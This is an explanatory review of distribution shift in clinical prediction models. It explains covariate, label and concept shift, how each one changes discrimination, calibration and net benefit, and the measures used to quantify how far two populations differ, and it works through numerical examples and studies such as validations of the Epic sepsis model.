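# Distribution shift between training and deployment populations: measuring robustness and choosing methods

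## What can differ between training and deployment populations

Distribution shift, or dataset shift, is a difference between the population that supplied a predictive model's training data and the population in which the model is used. The two populations may differ in age or illness, in how often the predicted event happens, or in how that event depends on the model's inputs. These differences often make predictions worse, and they are hard to avoid because the people who need predictions are seldom the people whose records trained the model. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where hospitals often adopt risk models that others developed.

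Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prolonged Length of Stay After Lung Resection*, built a model at Shanghai Chest Hospital to predict which patients would stay more than four days after lung surgery. They fitted it to the records of 536 patients, using thirteen variables known by the end of surgery, such as age, type of operation and blood loss. One of their measures was the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The AUC was 0.71 among the hospital's patients from 2021 to 2024, 0.72 among its patients from 2025, and 0.62 among 626 patients in Seoul.

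The two hospitals differed in many ways. Lobectomy, the removal of a whole lobe of the lung, made up 13% of the operations in Shanghai and 53% of those in Seoul. A four-day stay may also mean something different at each hospital, because length of stay depends on discharge rules, how surgeons manage chest tubes and the supply of beds. Long stays were about equally common, at 46.5% in Shanghai and 49.7% in Seoul, so comparing only the outcome rates would have revealed little of this. Zhu and colleagues could not say how much of the drop in performance came from each difference, and they could not rule out overfitting, in which a model picks up chance patterns from a small sample and would do worse on any new patients.

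*Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024) traces the problem to 1961, when Homer Warner implemented the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease and it failed on outside data. A follow-up study with data from three sites found similar failures and attributed them to differences in conditional probabilities between the sites.

### The joint distribution and two ways to split it

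The population whose data trained the model is the source population, and the population in which someone uses or tests it is the target population. A cohort is a defined group of people, such as one hospital's patients in one period, whose data an analyst treats together. The covariates, X, are the model's inputs, and the outcome, Y, is what it predicts. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of every combination of the two. As González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) set out in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, one can factor it in either of two equivalent ways:

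p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

p(x, y) = p(y) p(x|y)

The top line multiplies how common each kind of person is, p(x), by how often people of that kind have the outcome, p(y|x). The bottom line multiplies how common the outcome is, p(y), by how the covariates are distributed among people with and without it, p(x|y). Both always hold, but González and colleagues say that p(x) p(y|x) is the convenient form when the covariates cause the outcome, and p(y) p(x|y) when the outcome causes the covariates, as a disease causes its symptoms.

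In an invented example, the only covariate is a person's risk group, cohort A is the source, and cohort B is the target.

| | Cohort A | Cohort B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people at low risk | 80% | 40% |
| Share of people at high risk | 20% | 60% |
| Event rate in the low-risk group | 10% | 20% |
| Event rate in the high-risk group | 40% | 40% |
| Overall event rate | 16% | 32% |

The overall event rates in the bottom row follow from the other rows. They are 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16% in cohort A and 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 40% = 32% in cohort B. Each cohort can also be described by its overall event rate and the proportion of people at high risk among those with and without the event. In A, 50% of people with the event are at high risk, compared with about 14% of those without it. In B, the proportions are 75% and about 53%.

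### Covariate shift, concept shift and label shift

Under covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. If B had kept A's event rates of 10% and 40% in the two groups and differed only in its mix of people, the overall event rate would have risen from 16% to 28%. Clinical researchers often call this a change in case mix.

Under concept shift, p(y|x) changes. Low-risk people in B have the event twice as often as low-risk people in A, so the same covariate value corresponds to a different risk in each population.

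Label shift, also called prior probability shift, target shift or global drift, is a change in p(y) while p(x|y) stays the same. The outcome becomes more or less common, but the features of people who have it keep the same distribution, as do the features of people who don't. Suppose the event rate in A rose to 30% in this way. Half of those with the event and one in seven of the rest would still be at high risk, which puts 25% of the whole cohort in the high-risk group. The event rate would then rise from 40% to 60% in the high-risk group and from 10% to 20% among everyone else, so label shift changes p(y|x) too.

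Label shift requires p(x|y) to stay the same when the outcome rate changes. The event rate doubles between A and B, but p(x|y) changes too, because the people who have the event in B have different characteristics from those who have it in A.

Without outcomes from the target population, label shift and covariate shift can look exactly alike. For example, suppose a third hospital has sorted its patients into risk groups and found 25% at high risk, but has no outcomes yet. Its event rate is 17.5% if it differs from A by covariate shift and 30% if it differs by label shift, and both rates fit its records perfectly. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) makes the general point that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish the two shifts. The analyst then has to use knowledge of how the difference arose.

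### Where the differences come from

Referral and selection determine who enters a dataset. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022) relates the kind of shift to what selection depends on. If a person's chance of entering depends only on the covariates, selection causes covariate shift, as when developers train a model on adults and doctors apply it to children. If it depends only on the outcome, selection causes label shift. If it depends on the covariates and also, among people with the same covariates, on the outcome, both p(y|x) and p(x|y) will generally change.

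Real referrals tend to be of this last sort. Wan and colleagues cite a deep vein thrombosis model as an example of a shift in prevalence. Its developers used patients in secondary care, where the disease is more common, and its sensitivity and specificity were lower in primary care. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients that a model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients that it clears. Pure label shift changes neither at a fixed cut-off, because people with the disease look the same as before and so do people without it. The patients themselves, or the way doctors measured them, must therefore have differed too.

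Case mix can also change without any referral decision. Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models*, mention an ageing patient population and new facilities that bring in people from other groups. Label shift also has ordinary causes, such as a longer follow-up period, which gives more people time to have the event.

Practice differs between places and changes over time. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that scores hospital patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested its second version at four US health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own past patients. The AUC still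 ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37. Case mix may explain part of this variation, since the model did better where more patients already had sepsis in the emergency department. Hospital routine may also contribute, because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and hospitals differ in how quickly they can run one. This removed between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases from the analysis, depending on the site.

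The fact that someone ordered a blood test also carries information, apart from the result. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term clinical presence for what staff record and when. In intensive-care data from a Boston hospital, patients who arrived at weekends and did well had fewer tests than similar weekday patients. When clinical presence changes, the recorded covariates and their relation to the outcome both change, even if the patients and their illnesses are the same, so covariate shift and concept shift occur together. A model can itself change practice. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Martin and colleagues, 2026) points out that doctors who act on good predictions may improve outcomes, and so gradually undermine the relation the predictions depend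 on.

Differences in how sites measure and code data cause shifts unrelated to patients' health. *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury* reports that six sites each recorded the same injectable antibiotic, vancomycin, under a different set of drug codes. Only the training site's codes seemed to produce a signal strong enough for the model to detect. Differences in how outcomes are defined also cause shifts. Lasko and colleagues attribute part of the poor performance of Epic's earlier sepsis model to a more careful definition of sepsis in the external test data.

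Papers differ on which kind of shift a change in measurement causes. González and colleagues give a damaged sensor as an example of covariate shift, while Wan and colleagues expect concept shift when the measured predictors change and the outcome does not. Wan and colleagues seem closer to right. If a hospital's scales start to read five kilograms too high, a reading of 80 kg now comes from a person who weighs 75 kg and has the risk that goes with that weight, so p(y|x) for the recorded weight has changed.

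### What an unrecorded variable does

The hardest difference to handle is in a variable that nobody recorded. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (2020) describes a model that predicts heart disease from features such as obesity, trained on the general population and tested on recent smokers in a rehabilitation centre. The relation between obesity and heart disease risk differs between the two groups, which is concept shift. If smoking is the only unmeasured variable that differs, adding it to the covariates makes the relation the same in both groups, and the remaining shift is in the proportion of people who smoke.

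This could be happening in the low-risk group of the running example. Suppose that in both cohorts, 5% of the group's non-smokers and 30% of its smokers have the event. In cohort A, 20% of the group smoke, so the event rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. In cohort B, 60% smoke, so the rate is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20%. Risk given risk group and smoking status is the same in both cohorts. An analyst who has the smoking column would see a change in case mix, but without it the risk of low-risk people would appear to double. Whether a difference counts as covariate shift or concept shift therefore depends partly on which columns the dataset includes.

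Collecting the missing column is not always possible. Wan and colleagues describe an attempt to match people from the general population to sleep-clinic patients on every measured characteristic. Prediction still did not work equally well in the two groups, because nobody had measured all the reasons doctors refer people to a sleep clinic.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) treats hidden variables as the usual source of distribution shift. If a hidden variable acts only on the covariates, and the covariates drive the outcome, a change in its distribution causes covariate shift. If it acts only on the outcome, and the outcome drives the covariates, the change causes label shift. Usually it acts on both, and then covariate, label and concept shift can all occur at once. In one of the paper's simulations, the outcome rose with the covariate within every environment, but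 a regression on the pooled data gave a negative slope because the hidden variable had a different average in each environment.

### Mixtures, and a quarrel over names

Most real shifts, then, are mixtures. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) start from this premise in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. Some mixtures are simpler than others. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) considers a covariate shift and a label shift applied one after the other, in either order. Together they multiply the source distribution by one function of x and one function of y.

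No sequence of covariate and label shifts can turn A into B. The odds of the event in A are six times as high in the high-risk group as in the low-risk group (0.4/0.6 against 0.1/0.9), but in B they are only 2.7 times as high. Covariate shift multiplies the joint distribution by a function of x, and label shift multiplies it by a function of y, so neither can change that ratio.

Authors also use the same terms for different things. Covariate shift goes back to Shimodaira in 2000 and includes the condition that p(y|x) stays fixed. Elayan and colleagues keep this condition but call the shift case-mix shift. Jeanselme and colleagues keep it too, and their concept shift also requires p(x) to stay fixed. Wan and colleagues deliberately drop the condition, and Reddy and colleagues define covariate shift as any change in p(x). The move from A to B is a covariate shift on these last two definitions,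 but a combination of covariate shift and concept shift on the strict one. The strict definition seems more useful, since a remedy can rely on p(y|x) staying fixed, and it is the one used below.

### Discrimination, calibration and external validation

Discrimination is how well a model ranks people by risk. The AUC measures it, and for a yes-or-no outcome the C-index (or C-statistic) is the same number. For example, suppose a model assigns 10% to everyone at low risk and 40% to everyone at high risk. Among all pairs of one person with the event and one without in cohort A, the model ranks the person with the event higher in 43% and gives both the same risk in 50%. Ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.43 + 0.50/2 = 0.68.

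Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. Among people with a predicted risk of 40%, about 40% should have the event. The Integrated Calibration Index (ICI) is the average absolute gap between predicted risk and observed frequency, so a perfectly calibrated model has an ICI of 0. The model just described has an ICI of 0 in cohort A. If it had assigned 12% to the low-risk group, its predictions would be off by two percentage points for four fifths of the cohort, and the ICI would be 1.6 points. A model can rank people well and still be poorly calibrated, because halving every prediction would make all the risks wrong without changing the AUC.

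External validation tests a model on data collected separately from its development, at a later time or in another place. The results can differ greatly from the developer's own figures. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model, but *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three outside studies covering eleven sites and found an AUC of 0.65.

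How demanding the test is depends on the target population. Ploddi and colleagues imagine a heart-disease model fitted to hospital patients in Manchester. Trying it in hospitals across the UK tests what they call generalisability, because the Manchester patients are part of that population. Trying it on people who visit their family doctor tests transportability, because none of them come from the population that supplied the training data.

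## How each kind of shift damages predictions

Suppose a hospital has trained the model that predicts 10% and 40% for the two risk groups. Its predictions exactly match the true risks in cohort A, where its AUC is 0.68. Its performance elsewhere depends on which part of the joint distribution changes.

### Covariate shift

If the mix of people changes to B's 40% low risk and 60% high risk, but the event rates stay at 10% and 40%, every prediction is still right and the ICI stays at 0. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) proves this more generally. If predicted risk equals true risk for every kind of person in the source population, the ICI is zero for any new mix of the same kinds of people. The proof does not cover kinds of people missing from the source population, such as children when the training data came from adults.

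A model that already makes errors in A lacks this protection. If it assigned 12% to the low-risk group, its ICI would be 1.6 points in A, 0.8 points under B's mix, and 1.9 points in a cohort with 95% of people at low risk, because the share of people who receive the wrong prediction differs.

The AUC can change even when every predicted risk is correct, because it depends on how much risk varies within the cohort. In a cohort with 95% at low risk and 5% at high risk, it falls to 0.57, because nearly everyone gets the same prediction and most pairs tie. Under B's mix, it stays at 0.68 by coincidence. Van Amsterdam associates a lower AUC with more patients whose risk is close to 50%, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the 95/5 cohort has fewer such people than A.

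Losses of this kind are common. In *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*, Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022) ran 158 external validations of 104 published models on clinical trial data. The median C-statistic was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 in the trials. They also calculated the C-statistic each model would have had in the trial if its predicted risks had been exactly right, which depends only on how widely those risks vary. By this measure, about half of the loss came from a narrower mix of patients and half from wrong predictions. For models of acute coronary syndrome (heart attacks and related emergencies), almost all of the loss came from the patient mix. Trials admit patients by strict criteria, so patient mix may explain less of the loss in ordinary practice.

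### Why misspecified models suffer more

If the hospital leaves the risk group out of its model, covariate shift alone can break the model's calibration. The best single prediction in A is 16% for everyone, which is right on average. Under B's mix with unchanged risks, the average risk is 28%, so the model is 12 points too low. In the 95/5 cohort, the average is 11.5%, so the model is 4.5 points too high.

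A model is misspecified if no choice of its parameters reproduces the true p(y|x). Training looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss over the training population:

average loss = Σ p(x) L(x)

Here L(x) is the average loss among people with covariates x. A model with a separate prediction for each group can minimise every L(x) by predicting each group's true risk, so its best predictions don't depend on the shares p(x). A model with one prediction for everyone has to compromise, and its best prediction lies closer to the risk of the larger group, so it changes when the shares change. The best straight-line fit to a curved relation also depends on p(x). *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) recounts that Shimodaira showed in 2000 that, in such cases, the best fit to the training distribution can be far from the best fit to the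 target.

For correctly specified models there is a stronger result. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, studied the case in which the analyst has no outcomes from the target population. They proved that ordinary maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed source outcomes most probable, is then as good as any method up to a constant factor. Apart from a logarithmic factor, their bound on the extra loss in the target is proportional to

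Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n

where n is the number of source records and Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices, which measure how precisely a record from the source or target would determine the parameters. For the two-group model, the trace is the sum of each group's target share divided by its source share. It is 0.4/0.8 + 0.6/0.2 = 3.5 for a move from A to B's mix, and 2 for no move at all. The hospital would therefore need about 1.75 times as many records from A to predict equally well under B's mix, because only a fifth of the people in A are at high risk.

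Ge and colleagues argue that correct specification is increasingly realistic, since large models can represent almost any relation. That seems fair where data are plentiful, but a flexible model may still learn the relation badly from a few hundred patients. Flexibility also can't compensate for a variable that was never recorded, such as risk group.

### Concept shift

In the actual cohort B, low-risk people have a 20% risk, but the model still predicts 10% for them. Its prediction of 40% for the high-risk group remains correct. Low-risk people make up 40% of the cohort and their predictions are ten percentage points too low, so the ICI is 0.04.

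The AUC falls to 0.61. The model still puts the two groups in the right order, so no model using only this covariate could rank people better. Ranking has become harder because the groups are now closer in risk. Retraining on B would correct the 10% prediction but leave the AUC at 0.61.

Concept shift can also raise the AUC. If the event rate in B's low-risk group had fallen to 5%, the AUC would have been 0.72, although the model would have overestimated the risk of two fifths of the cohort. A steady or rising AUC is therefore poor evidence that predicted risks are still right. If the rate had instead risen to 50%, the model would have ranked the groups in the wrong order, with an AUC of 0.45.

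### Label shift

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses medical diagnosis as its motivating example of label shift. Label shift does not change sensitivity or specificity at any cut-off, so it does not change the AUC either. In the earlier example, when the event rate in A rises from 16% to 30%, flagging everyone in the high-risk group still gives a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 86%, and the AUC stays at 0.68.

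But the predicted risks are now too low, because the true risks have risen to 20% and 60%. The ICI is 12.5 points. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the event, rises from 40% to 60%. The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged people who don't have it, falls from 90% to 80%.

Bayes' rule explains the difference. The odds of the event in the high-risk group equal the odds in the whole cohort times a likelihood ratio, which is the share of people with the event who are high-risk divided by the share of people without the event who are high-risk. The shift leaves this ratio at 0.5/0.143 = 3.5 but raises the cohort's odds from 16:84 to 30:70. The odds in the high-risk group therefore rise from 0.67 to 1.5, and the risk rises from 40% to 60%.

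Van Amsterdam bases a rule of thumb on these results. Prognosis usually predicts an effect from its causes, so a change in case mix should alter discrimination but leave calibration unchanged. Diagnosis usually predicts a cause from its effects, so a change in case mix should alter calibration but leave discrimination unchanged. He tested part of this on 1,170 published validations of 342 cardiovascular models. The relative change in AUC had about eight times as much variance for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. This is weak support, because only 16 of the validations concerned diagnostic models and the data contained no usable measure of calibration.

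In the running example, moving from A's mix to B's with unchanged risks triples the share of people at high risk, yet the AUC stays at 0.68 and the ICI at 0. This is an exception to a claim van Amsterdam also makes, that the settings can't have differed meaningfully if discrimination and calibration both hold steady. He acknowledges in a footnote that one can construct such cases.

Real diagnostic tests often depart from pure label shift. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review in which sensitivity or specificity varied with prevalence in about a third of 23 meta-analyses. It also describes an exercise test for coronary artery disease whose positive likelihood ratio was 17.0 in people with systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140 and 3.8 in people with higher pressure.

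### Which properties of a marker carry over

Statistical guides often give simpler advice. For example, *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* recommends treating sensitivity and specificity as stable for practical purposes, and predictive values as changing with prevalence. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen, 2025) disputes this advice for markers that predict a future outcome.

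Some users apply a published risk equation unchanged to a new population, which assumes that predictive values carry over. Others adjust for prevalence by multiplying the odds of each predicted risk by the ratio of the event odds in the new population to those in the original. Sadatsafavi and colleagues show that this adjustment applies Bayes' rule, so for a yes-or-no marker it assumes that sensitivity and specificity carry over.

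To see when either assumption holds, they model the causes of the outcome directly. For example, a BRCA1 mutation is a marker for breast cancer. Some carriers never develop cancer, so cancer must also require some other factor, U. Some people without the mutation do develop cancer, so there must be an alternative cause, V. In the model, cancer occurs when a person has U and either the mutation or V. The marker's sensitivity, specificity and predictive values all follow from how common the three causes are and how they overlap.

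If only the frequency of the mutation differs between populations, both predictive values stay the same. This is covariate shift, and Sadatsafavi and colleagues find it implausible for most diseases, because the measured cause would have to be the only one that varies. They found no simple pattern of change in the causes that would keep both sensitivity and specificity constant.

In the numerical example, the mutation is present in 25% of the source population and 33% of the target population, U in 75% and 80%, and V in 50% and 67%. Prevalence rises from 47% in the source to 62% in the target.

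| | Risk with the mutation | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| True risk in the source | 75% | 37.5% |
| True risk in the target | 80% | 53% |
| Estimate for the target, predictive values kept | 75% | 37.5% |
| Estimate for the target, sensitivity and specificity kept | 85% | 53% |
| Estimate for the target, all causes changed equally | 83% | 51% |

Sadatsafavi and colleagues propose the method in the bottom row, which multiplies the odds of all three causes by the same number until the prevalence matches. They compared the methods by simulating 10,000 pairs of populations for each of several scenarios. Adjusting for prevalence improved on the unchanged equation in some scenarios and did worse in others. It generally helped when the three causes tended to rise and fall together. The new method did better still in that case, which is unsurprising because it assumes that the causes move together.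 They leave tests on patient data to later work.

They nonetheless want prevalence adjustment to be a standard step before anyone uses a risk equation in a population with a different event rate. In cohort B, this adjustment worsens calibration overall. The odds of the event are 2.47 times as high in B as in A, so the adjustment raises the model's 10% prediction to 21.5% and its 40% prediction to 62%. The true risks are 20% and 40%, and the ICI rises from 4 points to 14. Much of the difference in event rates comes from B's larger high-risk group, which the model already takes into account, so the adjustment counts it twice. Recalibration on B's own records can avoid this mistake.

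### When using a model is worse than not using one

How much these errors matter depends on what people do with the predictions. Suppose a doctor treats everyone whose predicted risk is at least t. A threshold of 20% implies that one necessary treatment is worth four unnecessary ones. Net benefit uses this exchange rate to combine true positives (TP, people treated who have the event) and false positives (FP, people treated who don't) among n people:

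net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Treating no one has a net benefit of 0. Treating everyone has a net benefit of π − (1 − π) × t/(1 − t), where π is the event rate and t is the threshold. This is positive when t is below π and negative when t is above π.

*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives exact conditions for a model to be worth using. Using the model is better than treating no one if the event rate among the people it flags is above the threshold, and better than treating everyone if the event rate among the people it doesn't flag is below the threshold.

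At a threshold of 15%, the model trained on A flags only the high-risk group. Its results under each shift are as follows.

| | AUC | ICI (points) | Net benefit of the model | Net benefit of treating everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort A | 0.68 | 0 | 0.059 | 0.012 |
| Covariate shift to a 40/60 mix | 0.68 | 0 | 0.176 | 0.153 |
| Covariate shift to a 95/5 mix | 0.57 | 0 | 0.015 | −0.041 |
| Label shift to a 30% event rate | 0.68 | 12.5 | 0.132 | 0.176 |
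| Cohort B | 0.61 | 4 | 0.176 | 0.200 |

Under covariate shift the model still beats both alternatives, though only slightly in the 95/5 cohort. Under label shift it is worse than treating everyone, although its AUC, sensitivity and specificity are the same as in A. In cohort B it is also worse than treating everyone, because the people it leaves untreated have a 20% risk, which is above the threshold. *Reply to ‘Interpreting the clinical utility and generalizability’* suggests expressing such differences as counts. In B, using the model instead of treating everyone is equivalent to finding about 24 fewer true positives per 1,000 people, with no fewer false positives.

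Predictions that are too high do harm at high thresholds. With a threshold of 50%, the original model flags nobody in B and does no harm. After the prevalence adjustment, it predicts 62% for the high-risk group and flags all of them, although only 40% have the event. The adjusted model's net benefit is −0.12, which is worse than treating no one.

Van Calster and Vickers found the same pattern in simulations in *Calibration of risk prediction models* (2015). When the threshold was below the event rate, models that underestimated risk were sometimes worse than treating everyone. When the threshold was above the event rate, models that overestimated risk were sometimes worse than treating no one. They also fitted a model to 150 Norwegian patients to predict whether the lymph nodes left after chemotherapy for testicular cancer contained only benign tissue, and tested it on 315 patients in Indiana.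 The share with only benign tissue was 52% in Norway and 27% in Indiana, and the AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.77. In Indiana, the model was worse than classifying everyone as benign at thresholds up to 15%, and worse than classifying no one as benign at thresholds between 65% and 90%.

Gulati and colleagues could assess net benefit in 132 of their validations. In 91% of these, the model did worse than the better of the two default policies at some threshold between half and twice the event rate. At a threshold equal to the event rate, it did worse in only 8%. Both default policies have a net benefit of zero there, so a model only has to flag a group with above-average risk to beat them. The 91% figure probably overstates the danger, because it counts a model as harmful even if it fails only at a threshold that no doctor would use.

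Beating both default policies is also a low standard. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* (Mishra, McClelland and colleagues) describes a miscalibrated model that beat both but would have been substantially more useful if recalibrated.

### Prolonged opioid use among veterans

In *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues (2025) studied a logistic regression trained on Stanford patients who had received an opioid around the time of surgery. The model predicts who will get a new opioid prescription between 90 and 180 days after the operation. The researchers applied it unchanged to 397,150 surgical patients of the US Veterans Health Administration, then retrained it on 80% of those patients and tested it on the rest.

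The outcome occurred in 14.7% of the Stanford patients and 34.3% of the veterans. The original model's AUC fell from 0.74 at Stanford to 0.70 among the veterans, and retraining raised it to 0.82. The original model's average area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of discrimination, rose from 0.37 at Stanford to 0.53 among the veterans. Random guessing also scores higher on this measure when the outcome is more common, so the rise is not evidence of a better model.

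Naderalvojoud and colleagues attribute part of the fall in AUC to the higher prevalence. Pure label shift can't lower the AUC, so the characteristics of patients with or without the outcome must also have differed. The study did not examine covariate shift. The large gain from retraining suggests that the covariates relate to the outcome differently among veterans, but some of the gain may have come from training on about nine times as many patients.

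At Stanford the model performed about equally well in every subgroup. Among the veterans, the AUC was 0.68 for patients with no opioid prescription from one year to 30 days before surgery, and 0.63 for those with one. The AUC gaps by ethnicity, depression and severity of other illness were only 0.01 or 0.02. Part of the loss within the two opioid groups may be a case-mix effect, since patients with the same opioid history are harder to tell apart.

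Calibration was reasonable overall, but among veterans with earlier prescriptions the model underestimated risk wherever it predicted less than 60%. The model had a higher net benefit than treating everyone or treating no one at thresholds of 10–50% at Stanford and 20–60% among all the veterans. For patients with earlier prescriptions, the threshold at which treating everyone has zero net benefit rose from about 20% to about 50%. This rise mainly reflects how common prolonged use was among these veterans, because that threshold always equals the group's own event rate. Naderalvojoud and colleagues interpret the rise as a loss of usefulness for a vulnerable group, but the underestimated risks are better evidence of a problem. Retraining did not remove the gap between patients with and without earlier prescriptions, and the researchers suggest training a separate model for each group.

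## Measuring how far apart two populations are

A hospital considering an outside model can immediately compare its patients with the development cohort, but it may wait years for enough outcomes to check the predictions. Distance measures summarize the difference between the two groups as a number. They differ in what they need and which changes they miss.

### One variable at a time

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the distribution of a single numeric variable, such as age, in two cohorts. For each value, it computes the share of each cohort at or below that value. Its statistic is the largest difference between the two shares. If low risk counts as 0 and high risk as 1, the statistic for cohorts A and B is 0.4, because 80% of A and 40% of B are at low risk. The test also gives a p-value, but with enough records even a trivial difference produces a tiny one, so the statistic is more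 informative.

The population stability index (PSI) sorts a variable into bins, often tenths of the source cohort, and compares the share of each cohort in each bin:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of the source and target cohorts in bin i. *A machine learning model for in-hospital mortality prediction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the customary bands, in which a PSI below 0.10 means the variable is stable and one above 0.25 means it has shifted substantially. The PSI for risk group between A and B is 0.72. Chance differences between small cohorts raise the PSI. With ten bins, cohorts of 1,226 and 280 patients drawn from the same population would have a PSI of about 0.04 on average.

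Neither measure can detect a change in how variables combine. Suppose half of each cohort smokes and half has diabetes, but in one cohort all the smokers have diabetes and in the other none do. Both measures would be zero for smoking and for diabetes.

### Whole distributions

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares whole distributions:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

For the covariates of cohorts A and B this gives

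KL(A‖B) = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.6) = 0.335

In the other direction, KL(B‖A) is 0.382. The PSI is the sum of the two divergences, 0.72.

The direction of KL matters most when one population contains people the other lacks. Suppose the source has only adults, and the target has the same kinds of adults plus 10% children. KL(source‖target) is only 0.105, although the model was trained on no children. KL(target‖source) is infinite. With continuous covariates, KL also requires estimating each population's density, which is hard with a few hundred patients and many variables.

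Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids estimating densities. The analyst chooses a function k, called a kernel, that scores how similar two people are. MMD then compares the similarity of people within each cohort with the similarity of people from different cohorts:

MMD² = E k(a, a′) + E k(b, b′) − 2 E k(a, b)

Here a and a′ are random people from A, b and b′ are random people from B, and E is the average. If k is 1 for two people in the same risk group and 0 otherwise, MMD² is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.44 = 0.32. A different kernel k would give a different value, and a poorly chosen one can hide a real difference between A and B.

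The Wasserstein distance between two populations is the smallest average distance that people in one would have to be moved to reproduce the other. To turn A into B, 40% of people must move from low to high risk, so the distance is 0.4 if the groups are one unit apart. Unlike KL, it stays finite when populations don't overlap, and it treats a cohort ten years older as further away than one a year older. But it depends on the units, so the analyst has to decide how many years of age equal one point of blood pressure.

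It is also hard to estimate with many covariates, because even two samples from the same population lie far apart, which inflates the estimate. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, note that this error shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/d), for N records and d covariates. With 20 covariates, halving it would take about a million times as many records. To reduce the error, they split each sample in half, measure the distance between the halves, and subtract the square of that distance from the squared distance between the populations.

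*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) treats choosing a test for high-dimensional data as an unsolved practical problem. It also points out that tests for covariate shift assume that p(y|x) is unchanged, an assumption the covariates alone can't confirm.

### Telling the cohorts apart with a classifier

Another approach is to train a classifier to predict which cohort each person comes from. If the cohorts are equally large, an accuracy or AUC near 0.5 means the classifier can't distinguish them. For A and B, the best classifier predicts B for high-risk people and A for low-risk people, which gives an accuracy and an AUC of 0.70.

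Clinical researchers call this a membership model. *Predicting prolonged work absence due to musculoskeletal disorders* used one to compare its development and validation samples, with both predictors and outcomes as inputs. If the two samples are nearly indistinguishable, good performance in external validation shows what *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* calls reproducibility, but is weak evidence of transportability to a different population.

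Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, object that membership models are usually linear and so miss complicated differences. A more flexible classifier would solve this problem, but their other objection is harder to avoid. A classifier learns whatever separates the cohorts best, which may have little to do with how similar the patients are. If two hospitals use different codes for the same drug, a classifier could tell their patients apart perfectly even if the patients were identical.

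They prefer an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record and then tries to reconstruct it. After training on source patients, it reconstructs the records of unfamiliar patients poorly, so the reconstruction error measures how far each patient is from the source population. The developers can share the trained network without sharing patient records. If the new population's records use different drug codes, identical patients would still look unfamiliar.

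| Measure | Covariates of A and B | Needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.40 | One ordered variable | Misses changes in combinations |
| PSI | 0.72 | One variable, in bins | Misses changes in combinations |
| KL(A‖B) | 0.335 | Both densities | Barely registers people missing from A |
| MMD² | 0.32 | A kernel | Depends on the kernel |
| Wasserstein | 0.40 | A distance between people | Overestimates with many variables |
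| Classifier AUC | 0.70 | Individual records from both cohorts | May rely on irrelevant differences |

### Where the populations do not overlap

None of the values in the table uses the outcome. Measuring concept shift requires comparing p(y|x) in the two populations at the same x, which is impossible where only one population has any people. For example, a source with no children has no event rate for children. Chen and Xia prove that any value for such a missing rate would be equally consistent with the source distribution, so the average difference in p(y|x) over the target population could be almost anything. Some earlier bounds on a model's target error include this average.

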